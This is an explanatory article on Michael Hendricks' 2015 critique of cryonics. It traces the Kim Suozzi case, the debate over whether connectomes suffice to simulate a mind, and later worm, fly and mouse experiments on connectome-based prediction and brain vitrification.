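# Michael Hendricks' 2015 article "The False Science of Cryonics"

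## The article and the news story it answered

"The False Science of Cryonics" is a short opinion article by Michael Hendricks, a neuroscientist who was then an assistant professor of biology at McGill University. MIT Technology Review published it online on 15 September 2015. Cryonics is the storage of a dead person's body or head at very low temperature, in the hope that future technology will bring the person back. Hendricks, who studies the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* (*C. elegans*), argued that no one can be brought back from a preserved brain, either by reviving the tissue or by simulating the mind on a computer. He added that people who profit from the hope of bringing people back deserve contempt.

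Hendricks was answering Amy Harmon's news feature *A Dying Young Woman’s Hope in Cryonics and a Future* (2015), which the New York Times published online on 12 September and on the front page of its print edition the next day. The Times did not publish Hendricks' article. That October it ran an opinion piece on a related question, "Will You Ever Be Able to Upload Your Brain?", by Kenneth D. Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think* is a reply to Miller, not to Hendricks.

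### Kim Suozzi and the hope of uploading

Harmon wrote about Kim Suozzi, who was studying cognitive science at Truman State University in Missouri when she had a seizure in early 2011. Her doctors found a glioblastoma, an incurable brain cancer that kills half of patients within two years even with standard treatment. The cancer came back in the spring of 2012. Suozzi had read about cryonics in books by the computer scientist Ray Kurzweil, and she chose the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, an Arizona non-profit that then held about 140 people in storage. Alcor charged $80,000 to preserve a head. About a third of the fee paid for on-call medical staff, and another third went into a trust for storage and eventual revival.

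She could not buy life insurance, the usual way of paying for cryonics, and her father refused to help. In August 2012 she asked Reddit users for donations. Some abused her, but others gave, including a Google engineer who offered to supply the whole sum if she fell short. A society of cryonics supporters also contributed, and her mother signed over a $10,000 insurance policy.

Suozzi moved to a hospice near Alcor's building in Scottsdale and stopped eating and drinking, so that she would die before the tumour destroyed more of her brain. She died at the age of 23. TheBlaze's *She Was 99 Percent Certain She Was Going to Die* (2015) gives the date as 17 January 2013. Alcor's technician could not touch her until a nurse had pronounced her dead, and the nurse took an hour to arrive.

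The team then restarted Suozzi's circulation with a CPR device, gave her drugs against clotting and swelling, and cooled her in an ice bath. At Alcor they removed her head and pumped a cryoprotectant, a kind of antifreeze, through the arteries of the brain. Water forms crystals when it freezes, and these tear brain tissue. A brain full of cryoprotectant can instead harden into a glass-like solid without ice. Cryobiologists call this process vitrification, and a vitrified brain can stay in liquid nitrogen indefinitely. But the cryoprotectant has to reach the tissue first, and a later scan raised doubts about how much of Suozzi's brain it had reached.

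Suozzi did not rule out that someone might one day repair her brain and wake it. She and her boyfriend, Josh Schisler, also imagined mind uploading, which means scanning a brain and running a simulation of it that has the person's memories and character. Neurons pass signals to each other at contacts called synapses, and uploading would require a map of which neurons connect to which, called a connectome. To make one, researchers cut preserved tissue into extremely thin sheets, image each sheet with an electron microscope and stack the images in a computer to trace each cell's branches. By 2015 they had done this only for tiny pieces of animal brain. Harmon reported that mapping a human connectome with the equipment of the time would have cost billions of dollars and taken thousands of years. According to the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, uploading would also require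 understanding what each circuit does.

Harmon presented all of this as unsettled. Winfried Denk of the Max Planck Institute of Neurobiology, who invented one of the mapping techniques, told her he could imagine a method for making a digital replica of a person's mind within about 40 years. Cori Bargmann of Rockefeller University, an architect of the Obama administration's brain research initiative, thought it was more than 50 years away, if it was possible at all. Jeffrey Lichtman of Harvard said nothing then under way came close to giving a patient reason to expect it.

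One of Harmon's main sources on the hopeful side was Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who had helped invent another mapping technique. He had also set up the Brain Preservation Foundation, which offered a prize to the first team to preserve the whole connectome of a small mammal. Hayworth would like to upload his own brain some day, and he believes that a map of its synapses could be enough to reconstruct a mind. Harmon called that belief controversial because many scientists think a simulation would require a far better understanding of how living brains work, and perhaps the molecular identity of every neuron. Harmon had therefore already reported in the feature the objection at the centre of Hendricks' article. Hendricks added a test case from the animal he studied in his laboratory and drew a much harsher conclusion.

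### Hendricks' argument

LabCritics' *Dr. Hendricks Scientific Manifesto Against Cryonics* summarizes the article as three objections: nobody knows what information a replica of a mind would need, nobody knows whether a cryonically stored brain contains that information, and a simulation of a person would not be that person.

Hendricks' evidence on the first point was the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists know all of its genes and all of its thousand or so cells, and by 2015 they had known the complete wiring of its 302 neurons for about 30 years. If anyone could upload or even roughly simulate a brain, it should be this one. Yet Hendricks wrote that the map alone "lacks most of the information necessary to simulate the mind of the worm", in a passage reprinted in Fight Aging!'s *Neuroscientists Are Also Capable of Incoherent Arguments Against Cryonics*. If a map is not enough to simulate 302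 neurons, the same approach is unlikely to work for billions. Some readers misunderstood the example. BioEdge's *Seeking eternal life in a freezer* reported him as saying that nobody can even map the worm's nervous system, when his point was that the map exists and is not enough.

A wiring diagram is not enough for a simulation because each synapse contains thousands of proteins and specialised fats, and their exact composition determines what the synapse does. Hendricks argued that the connectomics of 2015 recorded only whether a synapse was present. That suggests that two neurons may influence each other but reveals "little or nothing about the nature of this relationship", which a simulation has to reproduce. *In Defense of Cryonics* (2015), a blog post published the next day, disputed most of his conclusions but acknowledged this difficulty. It explained that some synapses excite the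 receiving neuron and others inhibit it, so a scan that records only their positions does not show whether a given connection will switch the next cell on or off. If each of ten synapses could be of either kind, the same diagram would fit 1,024 different circuits, even without accounting for the strength of each synapse.

Synapses can also change how they behave without any change in the wiring. Neuromodulators are chemical signals that alter the behaviour of neurons and synapses, and Hendricks pointed out that the same connections can work very differently depending on which mixture of these signals is present. Business Insider India's *The industry that froze a 23-year-old woman's head is peddling 'snake oil'* (2015) quoted this passage. Some of these signals also bypass synapses altogether and leave no structure that an anatomist could recognise.

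Hendricks argued that molecular details matter in a human brain as well as in a tiny worm. The chemical modifications of proteins, the pattern of active and silent genes and the placement of molecules within each cell do not, he wrote, "average out in a large nervous system". He held that engrams, the physical traces of memories, consist of these details. This claim extends his argument from simulation in general to personal identity. A good enough map of the wiring might recover memories if they are stored there, even though other details are lost, but if memories depend on fleeting molecular states, the person could be gone even with a perfect map. Hendricks asserted the second view and cited no experiment for it.

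Hendricks wrote that cryonics does not currently preserve these molecular features, and that even if it did, no existing technology could read them from a preserved brain.

Hendricks then assumed, for the sake of argument, that such a simulation was possible, but he thought it would not be the person who had died. To him, the simplest assumption was that copying a mind produces a second conscious being, "a new person who is like you" but whose experience you do not share. He called any suggestion that the dead can come back "snake oil", and complained that transhumanists, who want to use technology to escape the limits of the body, ask people to trust their intuitions about machines that do not exist while distrusting their intuitions about consciousness.

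In the last paragraph, Hendricks moved from the science of cryonics to the business. He expressed sympathy for anyone who pays $80,000 to freeze a brain, and wrote that those who profit from their hope "deserve our anger and contempt".

### Three claims of different reach

Apart from the question of copies, Hendricks made three scientific claims and moved between them without saying so. The wiring claim is that a map of connections is not enough to simulate a nervous system. The preservation claim is that cryonics as now practised does not preserve what makes up a person's memories and character. The impossibility claim is that revival or simulation from preserved tissue is beyond what technology can be expected to achieve.

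None of these claims entails the next. The wiring claim could be true and cryonics could still work, provided that the stored tissue holds more than the wiring. According to Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*, many connectome researchers themselves accept the claim in that form, summing up their position as "necessary, but not sufficient". R. Michael Perry objected in Cryonics magazine's *Cryonics Under Fire* (2016) that cryonicists never said the connectome would necessarily be enough. Alcor's *Cryonics is not Mind Uploading* went further and set simulation aside, since the organisation's default plan is to repair the original brain molecule by molecule. That plan does not require inferring a brain from a diagram, so the worm's connectome is no argument against it, and Hendricks' case depends on what the tissue has lost.

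The preservation claim concerns the methods of a particular time. Better methods could overturn it, and it gives no reason to expect that they must fail. Hendricks gave the least support to the impossibility claim, which needs the most because it has to cover every method that anyone might devise later.

Hendricks' own wording wavered on this point. He wrote that it "might be theoretically possible" to preserve the molecular features in dead tissue, though nobody was doing so, and in the next sentence that the technology to do it "does not yet exist even in principle". The two statements are compatible if "in principle" means that nobody has even sketched a workable method, and the word "yet" favours that reading. But he then accused the industry of confusing what is conceivable with "what is ever practically possible", and "ever" rules out future technology too. His argument began from what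 nobody knows, but by the final paragraph he was calling both reanimation and simulation "beyond the promise of technology" and "certainly impossible" with the tissue that cryonics companies store. It is unsurprising, then, that *In Defense of Cryonics* took him to mean that rebuilding a brain's function from its connectome will always be impossible.

Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology specialist on the editorial board of Alcor's magazine, wanted to know what Hendricks based his certainty on. The article had no references, so Merkle emailed him and asked for some. *Does Cryonics Offer False Hope?*, Merkle's account of the exchange, says that after several emails Hendricks sent a link to the website of the Brain Preservation Foundation, which Hayworth had founded to promote brain preservation. Research of that kind can show what a given method keeps or destroys, but not that no method will ever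 work. Merkle's own conclusion is no sounder. He took the absence of published refutations as a sign that cryonics probably works, but it may only mean that few scientists have thought the matter worth a paper.

Hendricks gave a much narrower account of his position within days of publication. In *Ken Hayworth’s personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, Hayworth had accused him of declaring uploading impossible because worm studies had failed, and Hendricks replied in a comment below it. He did not think they disagreed about most things. He wrote of the worm's nervous system, "It is in principle possible to simulate it, the connectome is not enough." He objected to selling a service based on technology that does not exist, which he compared to selling tickets to Mars in 2015. He had no objection to research on preserving tissue, and he had not dismissed any possible future technology.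 He had been provoked in part by excited reports that someone had "successfully uploaded" a worm. The robot in those reports ran on a model that only loosely followed the worm's connectome and whose settings were largely random.

In the comment, Hendricks also softened his claim about memory. He had written in the article that engrams consist of molecular details. Now he said they were "probably diverse and many could be non-structural", and he treated it as an open question whether learning leaves a visible trace in a worm's wiring. Together, these remarks withdraw the strong form of the impossibility claim. They leave in place the wiring claim and a preservation claim about the services then on sale. Hayworth agreed with him that nobody should be offering those services yet.

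Hendricks and Hayworth still disagreed partly because they meant different things by "connectome", as Robert McIntyre, who was developing a new way of preserving brains at the company 21st Century Medicine, pointed out in the same thread. Hendricks meant a diagram in which neurons are points and synapses are lines. Hayworth meant everything that an expert could work out from detailed electron microscope images of the tissue. For instance, an expert might identify a neuron's type from its shape, then infer from the type which molecules its synapses use and whether they excite or inhibit. McIntyre agreed that a connectome in Hendricks' sense could not simulate a worm. He asked whether one in Hayworth's sense could, and if not, which necessary detail could not be learned from the images combined with a complete general knowledge of worm neurons. Hendricks did not reply in the thread.

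## Experiments on whether wiring predicts brain activity

A circuit of three neurons shows why the wiring claim might be true. Suppose neurons A and B are both active, and each makes one synapse onto neuron C. Each synapse adds to C's input or subtracts from it, and C fires if the total is above zero. All the circuits below fit this description.

| Circuit | Effect of A on C | Effect of B on C | Total input to C | Response of C |
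|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | −1 | +2 | fires |
| 2 | −3 | +1 | −2 | stays silent |
| 3 | +1 | −3 | −2 | stays silent |

Every circuit has the same map, with A and B both connected to C. Circuits 1 and 2 respond in opposite ways because their synapses have opposite signs. Predicting what C does also requires knowing the synapses' strengths, because in circuits 1 and 3 A excites C and B inhibits it, but C fires in circuit 1 and not in circuit 3. Real neurons add further unknowns, such as the timing of signals and chemicals that travel outside synapses.

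### Hayworth's reply and the taste experiment

The Brain Preservation Foundation posted Hayworth's reply on 16 September 2015, the day after Hendricks' article appeared. Hayworth thought the worm was hard to simulate because biologists knew too little about how its types of neuron and synapse function. He expected decades of separate experiments to supply that general knowledge, so that a preserved brain would only have to show what was particular to one animal. He asked Hendricks whether biologists who knew every electrical property of worm neurons in general would still be unable to tell from one worm's connectome if it had learned to avoid an odour.

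Hayworth also denied that a synapse on a map reveals "little or nothing" about the relationship between two cells. Textbooks already described how the main synapses of the retina work, and researchers had been simulating retinas for two decades, although they used coarse connectivity statistics rather than electron microscope maps. He added that three-dimensional images of a synapse hold information about its strength, and that copying the connection weights of one artificial neural network into another, even imprecisely, produces a working copy. That comparison assumes much of what was in dispute, because the weights of an artificial network hold what it has learned, while Hendricks objected that a brain may keep some of what it has learned elsewhere.

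Hendricks answered with a study of taste in *C. elegans*. Worms learn to avoid salt concentrations that they experienced while starving. Ohno, Kato and colleagues (2014), in *Role of synaptic phosphatidylinositol 3-kinase in a behavioral learning response*, found that this training moves a form of the insulin receptor, DAF-2c, from the body of a taste neuron to the region of its synapses. Worms cannot learn to avoid the salt without this movement. The team then used light to switch on an enzyme that acts downstream of the receptor. Worms that had been attracted to the salt avoided it, as trained worms do, when the enzyme was switched on near the synapses but not when it was switched on elsewhere in the cell.

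The experiment shows that molecules at existing synapses can reverse a behaviour, but not that the synapses look the same afterwards. Hendricks recalled no evidence that their shape or connections had changed, but as far as he knew, nobody had checked with an electron microscope.

Hayworth's prediction depends on which of McIntyre's two meanings of "connectome" is used. Hendricks took Hayworth to be predicting that a connection would appear or disappear when a worm learns. Hayworth needed only some difference, however small, between detailed images of trained and untrained worms. McIntyre thought there probably would be one, but offered no experiment in support. For humans, he suggested the demanding test of extracting a memorised password from a preserved brain.

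### The worm's wiring and its activity

When Hendricks wrote, nobody had systematically measured how signals spread through the worm's nervous system. Randi, Sharma and colleagues did so for most of the head in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a focused beam of light and glow when active. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron and recorded the others, for up to 40 minutes per animal. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310 passed a strict statistical test for functional connection, meaning that stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

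To compare this with the wiring, they built a simulation that set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and its probable sign from gene expression data. Neuron pairs that the simulation predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more than others. But it predicted the size of the responses poorly, with an R² below zero, which means its predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time. The team then used a computer to find the signs and strengths that best matched the recordings, allowing only connections that were in the map. The fit improved but remained poor, so missing signs and strengths were not the only problem, at least within the simplified equations they used.

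Signals that travel outside the wiring explained part of the rest. A neuron called RID has few and weak outgoing synapses, yet stimulating it activated three types of neuron to which it has no direct connection. All three have receptors for neuropeptides, small proteins that RID releases and that can drift through the tissue from one cell to another. The responses shrank or vanished in mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only in this way, some of them in less than a second. This confirms Hendricks' point that some signals bypass synapses, but such signals may matter less in larger brains because drifting molecules take longer to cross them.

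The recordings are limited because the worms were immobilised and their genetic modifications made them sluggish. When free to move, they averaged 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. A wrong assumption in the simulation would also make the wiring look less informative than it is.

Later work suggests that this happened to some extent. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* describes two follow-up studies from the same laboratory, led by Andrew Leifer at Princeton. In one, the groups of neurons that are wired together mostly did not match the groups that respond together. In the other, *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, the researchers fitted a model to part of the 2023 recordings and used it to predict the rest. Although the model could send signals only along known connections,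 it captured responses even between neurons with no direct synapse, because signals could travel by indirect routes. It performed poorly when the researchers scrambled the map or removed the restriction. Mi, Xu and colleagues (2022) had already found, in *Connectome-Constrained Latent Variable Models of Whole-Brain Neural Activity*, that the worm's connectome helps predict the activity of neurons withheld from a model.

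The wiring therefore carries a good deal of information about activity, but in these studies the researchers could use it only with recordings from living worms. This supports Hendricks' view that the map alone is not enough. It also fits Hayworth's expectation that experiments on other animals would supply the general knowledge needed to interpret a map.

### Where simulation of the worm stands

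No model yet reproduces the whole worm neuron by neuron, but some have partly succeeded. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models about 15 neurons that control crawling, driven by more than 100 others that connect to them. The model's parameters were set using whole-brain recordings, and it reproduces the seemingly random switches between crawling forwards and backwards.

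OpenWorm, an open-science project to simulate the worm, models all 302 neurons and connects them to a simulated body. Under its design document *DD002* (2026), the model succeeds if its crawling comes within 15% of measurements from real worms. This is a useful engineering target, but meeting it would be weak evidence that the model's neurons work like the worm's.

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed how weak such evidence can be. They connected the worm's connectome to a simulated fruit fly. They sent readings from 148 sensors on the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of six legs. The simulated fly walked like a real one, but all the learning took place in the artificial network, and a randomly connected set of neurons would have worked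 as well as the worm's. They concluded that "behavioral fidelity is achievable without biological fidelity". Their warning applies to the reports of an "uploaded" worm that annoyed Hendricks in 2015, and to more recent claims of the same kind.

The Transmitter's *Whole brain bottom up neuroscience* explains that existing datasets are too small to build a model of the whole worm from the interactions of its neurons. Researchers also collected the wiring, gene activity and neural recordings from different worms, which makes the three hard to combine. The wiring map is also incomplete. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), researchers often miss gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between neurons, and need higher-resolution scans to find them reliably.

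### Predictions from the fly's connectome

Wiring has predicted activity much better in the fruit fly. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They took the number of synapses from electron microscope maps, and used gene expression data to determine whether each connection excites or inhibits. They did not know how quickly each type of neuron responds, its resting voltage, or the strength of a single synapse between each pair of types. By assuming that neurons of one type are alike, they reduced these unknowns to 734 numbers. Without the connectome, they would have had to estimate more than a million.

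They then trained the model to detect motion in video clips, adjusting the 734 numbers until it did the task well, without using any recordings of fly neurons. They repeated the training to produce 50 versions of the model, which they checked against 26 earlier studies of real flies. Some visual neurons respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. Experiments had established the preference of 32 cell types, and the median prediction across the versions was right for all 32. The versions also identified the neurons known to respond to moving edges.

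The same experiment contains a real example of the three-neuron problem. A cell type called T4c responds to upward motion in the living fly. Every version of the model had the same connectome and synapse signs, but T4c responded to upward motion in some versions and downward motion in others, and in others it had no preferred direction. The versions that got the direction right did only slightly better at the video task they were trained on, with an average error of 5.297, against 5.316 for those with the direction reversed. By giving the models less information, the team found that the models needed the synapse signs to predict a cell's response to brightness, and the synapse counts as well to predict its preferred direction.

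This method suits a motion detector because researchers know what the circuit is for. Nobody can specify what task a circuit storing someone's childhood memories performs, so the method would not carry over directly to human memories.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated a fly's whole central brain, about 127,400 neurons, without training the model on a task. When a simulated neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of each neuron it contacts, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold, and then its voltage resets. The physical constants came from earlier studies, and the team had to choose only one number, the effect of a single synapse.

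When the team activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, a motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis also became active, as happens in real flies. When they shuffled the strengths of the connections, this happened in only 1 of 100 simulations. The simulation also predicted that a little-understood class of taste neurons would suppress feeding, although biologists had thought these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. When the team used light to activate these neurons in living flies, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar, as predicted.

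Overall, 91% of the 164 predictions that the team could test were consistent with experiments. That figure overstates the model's predictive ability a little. In the largest set of tests, on 106 cell types, the model was right for 101, but only 14 types actually made the fly extend its proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have been right for 92. Without those tests the accuracy was 84%, which is still impressive for such a crude model. The model did badly on inhibitory neurons because every simulated neuron is silent until something excites it, leaving no background activity to suppress. It also failed on a neuron that appears to depend on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

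### What the images show besides connections

Shiu and colleagues knew which synapses excite and which inhibit largely from computer analysis of images. Hendricks wrote that the connectomics of 2015 recorded only whether a synapse was present, which is no longer true. Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, trained a neural network on images of fly synapses to identify their chemical transmitter, which largely determines whether a synapse excites or inhibits. The transmitters of the training synapses were already known. Human experts cannot reliably identify transmitters from such images in insects. The network correctly identified which of six transmitters was present for 87% of synapses in neurons outside its training data, and for 94% of neurons when it combined the evidence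 from all of a neuron's synapses.

Hayworth and McIntyre had this kind of inference in mind, and it needed general knowledge from other flies before it could work. But the network identified only about a third of the cell types known to use serotonin, and the method assumes that each neuron uses only one of the six transmitters. It does not identify any of the roughly 53 neuropeptides and peptide hormones that fly neurons use. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* notes that the receptors on the receiving cell also help determine whether a synapse excites or inhibits it.

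Images also give some idea of a synapse's strength. The University of Zurich's *Size of Connections between Nerve Cells Determines Signaling Strength* describes a 2021 test of this by Simone Holler and colleagues in slices of mouse cortex. They put electrodes into two neighbouring neurons, activated one and measured the response of the other, then found the synapses between the same two cells under an electron microscope. Larger synapses produced stronger signals. So a researcher can estimate strength from size, which the simplest kind of wiring diagram leaves out. The study also found that a synapse can release several packets of transmitter at once, rather than one, as usually believed, so its output can vary more than biologists had thought.

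Researchers need other methods to see particular molecules. One candidate is expansion microscopy, in which they swell tissue in a gel so that a light microscope can resolve much finer detail, and attach labels to chosen proteins. In principle, this could show the wiring and the molecules at each synapse in the same animal, including a receptor such as DAF-2c. But the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* still lists reliable expansion and protein labelling in worms as a future task.

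### A typical animal and a particular one

Almost all of these experiments are about what animals of a species have in common. Randi and colleagues averaged their results over 113 worms. Lappalainen and colleagues assembled their map from partial reconstructions and repeated it across the eye. Shiu and colleagues took the wiring of one fly and tested their predictions on others, which worked because flies are built alike. A simulation could pass all of these tests without containing anything the original fly had learned. Uploading a person would require capturing how that person's brain differs from everyone else's.

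Wiring differs even between worms. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009) puts the reproducibility of connections between worms at more than 75%, which leaves room for considerable variation. Nobody knows how much of this variation comes from experience and how much from chance. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* proposes mapping 100 worms to measure how much they vary.

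*Sleep is required to consolidate odor memory and remodel olfactory synapses* (Chandra, Farah and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to answering Hayworth's question about odour. The researchers trained worms to ignore butanone, a smell that normally attracts them, by repeatedly exposing them to it without food. The worms then slept and still remembered the lesson 16 hours later. The researchers had attached one half of a fluorescent protein to a smell neuron and the other half to its partner neuron, so that the halves joined and glowed where the two cells formed synapses. The glow was weaker in worms that remembered than in worms trained with a plain solution. When the researchers kept worms awake for the first two hours after training, the worms lost the memory and the glow did not weaken.

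At least one kind of lasting memory in the worm comes with a visible change in its synapses, a possibility Hendricks had left open in 2015. But the glow fell in both groups during the first two hours, and a difference between them appeared only later, although the trained worms had already learned. This marker therefore would not have revealed the memory soon after training.

Taste learning may work in yet another way. In *DAF-2c signaling promotes taste avoidance after starvation in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Tomioka, Jang and Iino (2022) found that releasing an insulin-like signal is enough to make worms avoid the taste. They suggest that continuing activity in other neurons may keep its receptor switched on. If so, part of the memory lies in ongoing signaling between neurons, which a map of synapses might not show.

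Chandra and colleagues compared group averages, using a fluorescent label instead of an electron microscope. Hayworth had asked about a single animal, so to answer him, someone would have to take detailed images of individual worms and work out from those images alone which worms had been trained.

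## What preserved brains have been shown to keep

A method of reading memories from a brain is no use if storage has already destroyed them. Researchers can test Hendricks' preservation claim by checking under a microscope whether preserved tissue is structurally intact, rewarming it to see whether it works, or measuring its molecules. A good result in one test does not guarantee a good result in another. A chemically fixed brain can look intact under the microscope even though none of its cells will ever work again.

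### Kim Suozzi's brain

Suozzi's brain went without a blood supply for about an hour while Alcor's team waited for the nurse. According to Alcor's *Cryopreservation of Kim Suozzi* (2014), her boyfriend saw her last breath at about 5:55 in the morning, and her family packed ice around her head during the wait. The team began chest compressions at 7:03, started washing out her blood at 9:59 and pumped in cryoprotectant between 10:19 and 13:15.

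In 2014 Alcor judged that the attempt to protect Suozzi's brain with cryoprotectant had achieved almost nothing. Cryoprotectant normally shrinks the brain away from the skull by drawing out water, but Suozzi's brain had hardly shrunk. A CT scan, which shows the density of tissue, seemed to confirm that little cryoprotectant had gone in. Harmon reported that the scan suggested some protection in the outer layer of the brain and none beneath.

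The reading was wrong because, as Alcor's *Corrigendum (correction) for Case A-2643* explains, staff had interpreted the scan without calibrating it. A calibration in October 2015, a month after Hendricks' article, showed that about half of the brain, excluding the tumour and the fluid-filled spaces, contained roughly enough cryoprotectant to vitrify. Most of the rest had at least 50% of the target concentration. On the scale Alcor uses, tissue with 80% or more of the target forms no ice, while tissue with 40% to 70% partly freezes. The temperature records also fit this account. Water gives off heat as it freezes, which temporarily slows the cooling, and neither of the two probes in contact with the brain recorded such a slowdown.

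Suozzi's brain therefore fared better than Harmon reported, but ice probably formed in about half of it. Alcor now thinks the hour's delay kept the brain from shrinking, because a lack of blood flow makes the brain's blood vessels leaky and lets cryoprotectant through. The delay could still have harmed her synapses. A CT scan can show where the cryoprotectant went, but it is far too coarse to show synapses or the condition of the brain's wiring.

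### How vitrification damages tissue

The walls of the brain's blood vessels form the blood-brain barrier, which keeps many substances out of the brain. Water crosses it more easily than most cryoprotectants do. When a team pumps in a concentrated solution, water leaves the tissue faster than the cryoprotectant can replace it, and the brain shrinks. Raising the concentration slowly can reduce the shrinkage, but cryoprotectants are toxic, and the longer exposure does more harm.

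Aschwin de Wolf, the editor of Cryonics magazine, described the results in its first issue of 2016. In Alcor's best cases, where the brain had gone only a short time without blood flow, scans showed that it had shrunk to almost half its natural size. He also repeated his earlier suggestion that the brain probably loses its viability, or capacity to live again, about halfway through the perfusion, which he blamed on the toxicity of the cryoprotectant.

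Once the solution has turned to glass, further cooling can make it contract unevenly and crack, and a crack may cut every nerve fibre in its path. Alcor slowed the cooling of Suozzi's head at −110 °C to limit cracking and took about four days to bring it close to −196 °C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

### Frozen worms and chilled people

On 19 October 2015, MIT Technology Review published a reply to Hendricks by David Crippen, Robert Shmookler Reis, Ramon Risco and Natasha Vita-More. They agreed that a mind is more than its synaptic connections, but argued that people can preserve a brain without understanding it. Laboratories store human embryos for decades without knowing every detail of how a cell works. Below about −120 °C, molecular activity slows by more than 13 orders of magnitude, so a reaction that takes one second in a living cell would take more than 300,000 years.

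This answers part of Hendricks' case well. The complexity of a synapse makes it hard to simulate, but cold stops complicated chemistry as effectively as simple chemistry. It is still unclear how much damage the brain suffers before it is cold enough, and the reply cited three pieces of evidence on this.

The first result came from *C. elegans*, the worm Hendricks studies. In *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Caenorhabditis elegans*, Vita-More and Barranco (2015) exposed newly hatched worms to benzaldehyde, an attractive smell, every hour for eight hours while they fed. Worms exposed to such a smell at this age are more strongly drawn to it as adults. A day later, they vitrified some of the worms and kept them in liquid nitrogen for 30 minutes. They froze others slowly and kept them at −80 °C for two weeks. Nearly all the vitrified worms survived, compared with about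 20% of the slowly frozen ones.

When the worms were adults, the researchers put them in the middle of a plate marked from −6 to +6, with benzaldehyde at the +6 end, and recorded where they went. Among worms that had never been cold, trained worms averaged 4.23 and untrained worms 1.34. Trained worms that had been vitrified averaged 0.72 lower than trained worms that had never been cold, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance. But each of the ten groups had only about seven test runs, so the researchers could have missed a partial loss of memory.

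The experiment shows that a learned preference can survive a complete halt in a worm's chemistry. But the worms were alive and healthy when they went into storage, and they are so small that they cool and warm almost instantly. This kind of learning also depends on a single pair of neurons. Alcor paid for the study, and no independent team has replicated it, as one of its authors acknowledges with colleagues in *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*.

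The second piece of evidence was that rabbit brain tissue can still undergo long-term potentiation after storage at very low temperature. Long-term potentiation is a lasting increase in the strength of a synapse after intense stimulation, and neuroscientists regard it as one of the mechanisms of memory. The cryobiologist Greg Fahy and his team at 21st Century Medicine, which developed Alcor's cryoprotectant, tested slices of rabbit brain in 2009. Harmon reported that Hayworth was not persuaded, because a slice's response to electricity does not show that connections have survived throughout a brain. A slice half a millimetre thick can absorb cryoprotectant from outside, but a whole brain has to receive it through the blood vessels.

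The reply's third argument was based on people who recover after extreme cold. Electrical activity in the brain stops below about 18 °C, and surgeons sometimes cool patients to stop it. Anna Bågenholm, a Swedish radiologist, recovered after a skiing accident trapped her under ice, although she had been clinically dead for more than two hours. Long-term memories therefore do not depend on continuous electrical activity. But these patients' brains did not freeze, contained no cryoprotectant and stayed far warmer than the temperatures used in cryonics.

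Crippen and his co-authors also took encouragement from organ research, which had by then succeeded in storing and transplanting sheep ovaries and rat limbs. In *Scientists Just Revived Pig Kidneys Frozen for a Year*, Phelan (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Minnesota have since cooled pig kidneys to −150 °C with minimal damage to their vital functions. This is impressive for an organ roughly the size of a human kidney. But a brain, unlike a kidney, has to keep what its owner learned as well as work again.

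### Mouse brain tissue that worked again

The best evidence that brain function can survive vitrification comes from the mouse hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) first worked with slices 0.35 millimetres thick. They raised the concentration of cryoprotectant in steps to 59%, cooled the slices on a copper cylinder at about 130 °C per second, and stored them for up to seven days. They then rewarmed the slices quickly and washed out the cryoprotectant.

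Some cells were swollen at first, but a few hours later electron microscope images of the slices looked the same as images of fresh tissue. Neurons fired and signals crossed synapses, though some neurons became harder to excite. After a burst of stimulation, the response at one well-studied set of synapses rose to 158% of its starting level in fresh slices and 138% in vitrified ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

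Most of the harm, as measured by oxygen use, came from the cryoprotectant chemicals, and turning the tissue to glass (vitrification) added very little. Fresh tissue consumed 173 picomoles of oxygen per minute, tissue loaded with cryoprotectant but not vitrified consumed 135, and vitrified tissue consumed 131.

Whole brains were much harder to preserve. The team left each brain in the skull and pumped cryoprotectant through its blood vessels. When they raised the concentration gradually, the brain shrank to less than 45% of its normal weight and its synapses no longer responded. Alternating full-strength cryoprotectant with a rehydrating solution worked better, keeping the brain at about 70% of its normal weight. After one to eight days at −140 °C, they rewarmed the brains and cut slices from the hippocampus. Signals crossed the synapses in these slices, and long-term potentiation was as strong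 as in fresh tissue.

Only one attempt in three gave usable tissue, and the researchers excluded brains with no detectable activity, so they describe the results as a possible best case. They tested slices, which die within 10 to 15 hours anyway, so they did not show a whole brain working again. They warn that the tissue was already close to the largest size their cooling and warming methods can handle, and that healthy mice are a poor guide to people who have just died.

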